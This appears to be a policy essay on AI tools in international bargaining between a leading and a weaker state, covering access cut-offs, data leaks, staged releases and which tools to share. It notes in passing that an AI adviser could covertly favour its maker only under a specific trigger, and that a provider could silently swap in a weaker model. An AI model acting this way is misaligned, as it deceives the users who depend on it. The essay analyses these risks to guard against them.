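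Using this leverage, or even revealing it, encourages customers to leave. According to DW, European lawmakers called Washington's control a "kill switch", and one said they wouldn't buy models that someone could turn off overnight. A leader that wants lasting influence therefore has reason not to use this leverage. But the lawmakers' threat is credible only if they have good alternatives, and for the hardest tasks the alternatives were still months behind.

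A leader could also withdraw part of a service without telling anyone. When Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A less honest provider could skip the notice and give a follower the weaker model during an important week of talks. The follower might never find out. In *Project Deal*, volunteers rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger agent's.

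### Whose side is the tool on?

A shared tool may favor the leader that built it even if the leader never cuts off access. Suppose an adviser built by the leader lowers the follower's result by 2 points out of 100 in each negotiation, and results normally vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, the follower would need results from about 440 comparable treaty negotiations, which is more than any foreign ministry has. It would need that many even if it already knew exactly what an unbiased adviser would achieve on average.

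The follower could run thousands of simulated negotiations instead. This would catch a crude bias, but an adviser might favour its maker only in talks with its maker's government, and only when the stakes were high. The follower would have to guess the trigger to test for it.

Leaks are a simpler problem and probably a more common one. A minister who asks an adviser "Could we live with 26?" shows anyone who can read the question that the country might accept 26. In the basic bargaining model, a follower without tools gets 37.5. Suppose a hosted adviser would raise this to 42.5 if the follower's questions stayed private. If the leader saw them, it would learn that the follower would settle for 25, and would offer 26. The follower then does better on average with the adviser only if the chance of a leak is below about 30%.

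Companies have good reasons to keep records of what customers ask. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and OpenAI may review a customer's past conversations if it suspects misuse. But a foreign ministry using Fable under the usual terms would leave a month of its questions with an American company. OpenAI says it is working with business customers on ways to detect misuse while preserving privacy, including safety controls that customers run themselves, though a government would still have to trust whoever designed those controls.

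A follower that runs an open model on its own computers avoids leaks to a provider. It could use that model for its most sensitive questions and a better hosted model for everything else, but it would then be using the weaker model on the questions that mattered most.

Parties that share an AI mediator have to decide who can switch it off. If the leader hosts the only copy, it can cut off the follower much as it could any other customer. Each side could instead keep a complete working copy on its own territory, as Oppenheimer's panel proposed for nuclear plants, so neither would lose everything if the partnership ended.

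### Should anyone get a head start?

The best argument for staged access comes from cybersecurity. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good model in four months. If defenders get the model now and fix 200 flaws a month, the attackers will find only 200 left. Each repair is permanent, so a short head start gives lasting protection.

That argument depends on how fast defenders work. If they made 50 repairs a month, the attackers would still find 800 flaws. It also depends on who counts as a defender. A foreign hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs its software, but nobody on the American list is checking the hospital's own systems. In an open letter, more than 170 technology executives made a similar complaint about the June ban, arguing that it took the strongest tools away from defenders while China's abilities were advancing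 rapidly.

Whoever decides who goes first also holds power. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Published criteria would make it harder for officials to reward friends with early access, though officials would still have to interpret the criteria.

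Most of the case for giving defenders the tools first doesn't apply to bargaining. A government can't repair its reservation value the way a company repairs software, and a treaty won during a head start can long outlast it. If a leader uses a seven-month lead to win 74 instead of 62.5 in a thirty-year agreement, the follower will still be bound by the worse terms long after it has equally good tools. A staged release could prevent this if everyone agreed not to sign major treaties until the last group had access, or if treaties signed in the meantime expired early.

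A head start does make sense for a few protective tools, but the weaker side should get it. A program that checks a draft contract for hidden losses, or warns a delegation that its messages aren't secure, helps its user avoid harm and gives little power over anyone else. The side that is ahead could release these tools before using its own new AI negotiator.

The order in which governments test a tool can also affect the result. The American government wanted to test models before Britain did. For a cyber risk, that delay may matter little if Britain can still test the models before release. It would matter more for a mediator meant to be neutral. If only the leader's agencies could examine the mediator while its design was still changing, they could ask for changes without the follower knowing.

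### Which tools to share first

A leader has a selfish reason to share some tools and keep others to itself. The table uses the basic model, in which the leader gets 62.5 and the follower 37.5 without tools. It assumes that a follower won't believe an auditor that only the leader controls, and that sharing restores an even split of the surplus.

| Tool | Leader and follower get if the leader keeps it | Leader and follower get if both have it |
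|---|---|---|
| Forecaster that reveals the other side's reservation value | 74 and 26 | 62.5 and 37.5 |
| Persuader that moves 5 from the other side to its user | 67.5 and 32.5 | 62.5 and 37.5 |
| Verifier that makes a deal worth 20 more | 62.5 and 37.5 | 72.5 and 47.5 |

Sharing the verifier raises the leader's payoff by 10, while sharing the forecaster lowers it by 11.5. Verification is therefore the tool leaders are most likely to share willingly, and followers will probably have to get private forecasting and persuasion tools from open models or build their own. A leader that kept the verifier to itself could still use it, for example to police an embargo, but would give up the extra value from deals that need the follower's trust.

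Verification is also the hardest to build. Forethought ranks six kinds of coordination technology roughly by how achievable they are today, and confidential monitoring comes last. "Fast facilitation" comes first. An AI system briefly interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, works out where they agree and disagree, and revises a proposal until most of them can accept it. Rivals could start sharing a tool like this now on minor matters, such as a meeting agenda, where a biased summary would do limited harm and each side could check it against what its own people had said.

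The AI intermediary that Yang and Nyarko tested would be another good early choice, because it improves a deal after both sides have agreed on it, and either side can refuse the changes. For arbitration, Forethought suggests letting an AI system reach its own conclusions alongside the regular process, which still makes the decision. Two governments could likewise run a joint auditor alongside human inspectors for a few years, and see where it disagreed with the inspectors before relying on it. Agreement on easy cases wouldn't prove that the auditor could catch a clever cheat, so each government should also be allowed to hide things on purpose to see if the auditor finds them.

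Starting this early matters because a promise to share something that doesn't exist yet is worth little, as with Reagan's offer to share his missile shield. A follower can begin testing even a poor auditor today.

The effect of sharing forecasts depends more on what is being forecast. Two countries can safely share a forecast of a disease outbreak or a storm, because both want to prepare for it. If the forecast would show which of them will suffer, they should agree to share the losses before seeing it. A forecast of how a particular government will respond to an ultimatum mainly helps whoever is sending the ultimatum, and publishing the forecasting tool would give every other government the same ability to plan ultimatums.

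Persuasion tools should probably be released or shared last. If the two sides' tools cancel out, neither government gains, but voters in both countries face twice as much persuasion. A follower still needs some defence if the leader already has such a tool. Systems that check claims or limit message length would help the follower without giving it a persuasion tool of its own.

### When the follower is still weaker

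Sharing the software still leaves some parties with fewer data centres and aircraft than others. How much the difference in computing power matters depends on the task. Suppose both sides have the same forecasting model, but the leader can run 1,000 simulated futures and the follower only 100. For an event that has an even chance of happening in each simulation, the follower's estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points and the leader's by 1.6. Errors in the model itself, which both sides share, are probably larger than these sampling errors.

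Now suppose both sides are searching a draft treaty for loopholes, and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular one. The follower has about a 10% chance of finding it and the leader 63%, so the same model is far more useful to the leader. A leader that was serious about sharing could lend computing power along with the model, as Anthropic has promised to do for American government testers, or both sides could search the draft together and publish every loophole they found.

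Differences in force are harder to offset. An auditor that reported where the follower kept its missiles would help the leader plan an attack. If that raised the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, the follower would lose the 10 it had gained from the shared verifier. The auditor should therefore report only whether each side has kept its promise, and leave out locations and quantities wherever it can.

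The result also depends on the leader's private tools. If they have already raised its chance of winning to 0.75, a shared verifier that adds 20 in value still leaves the follower worse off than before either side had any tools. To make up the difference, the leader would have to give the follower a larger share of the new value or accept limits on its private tools.
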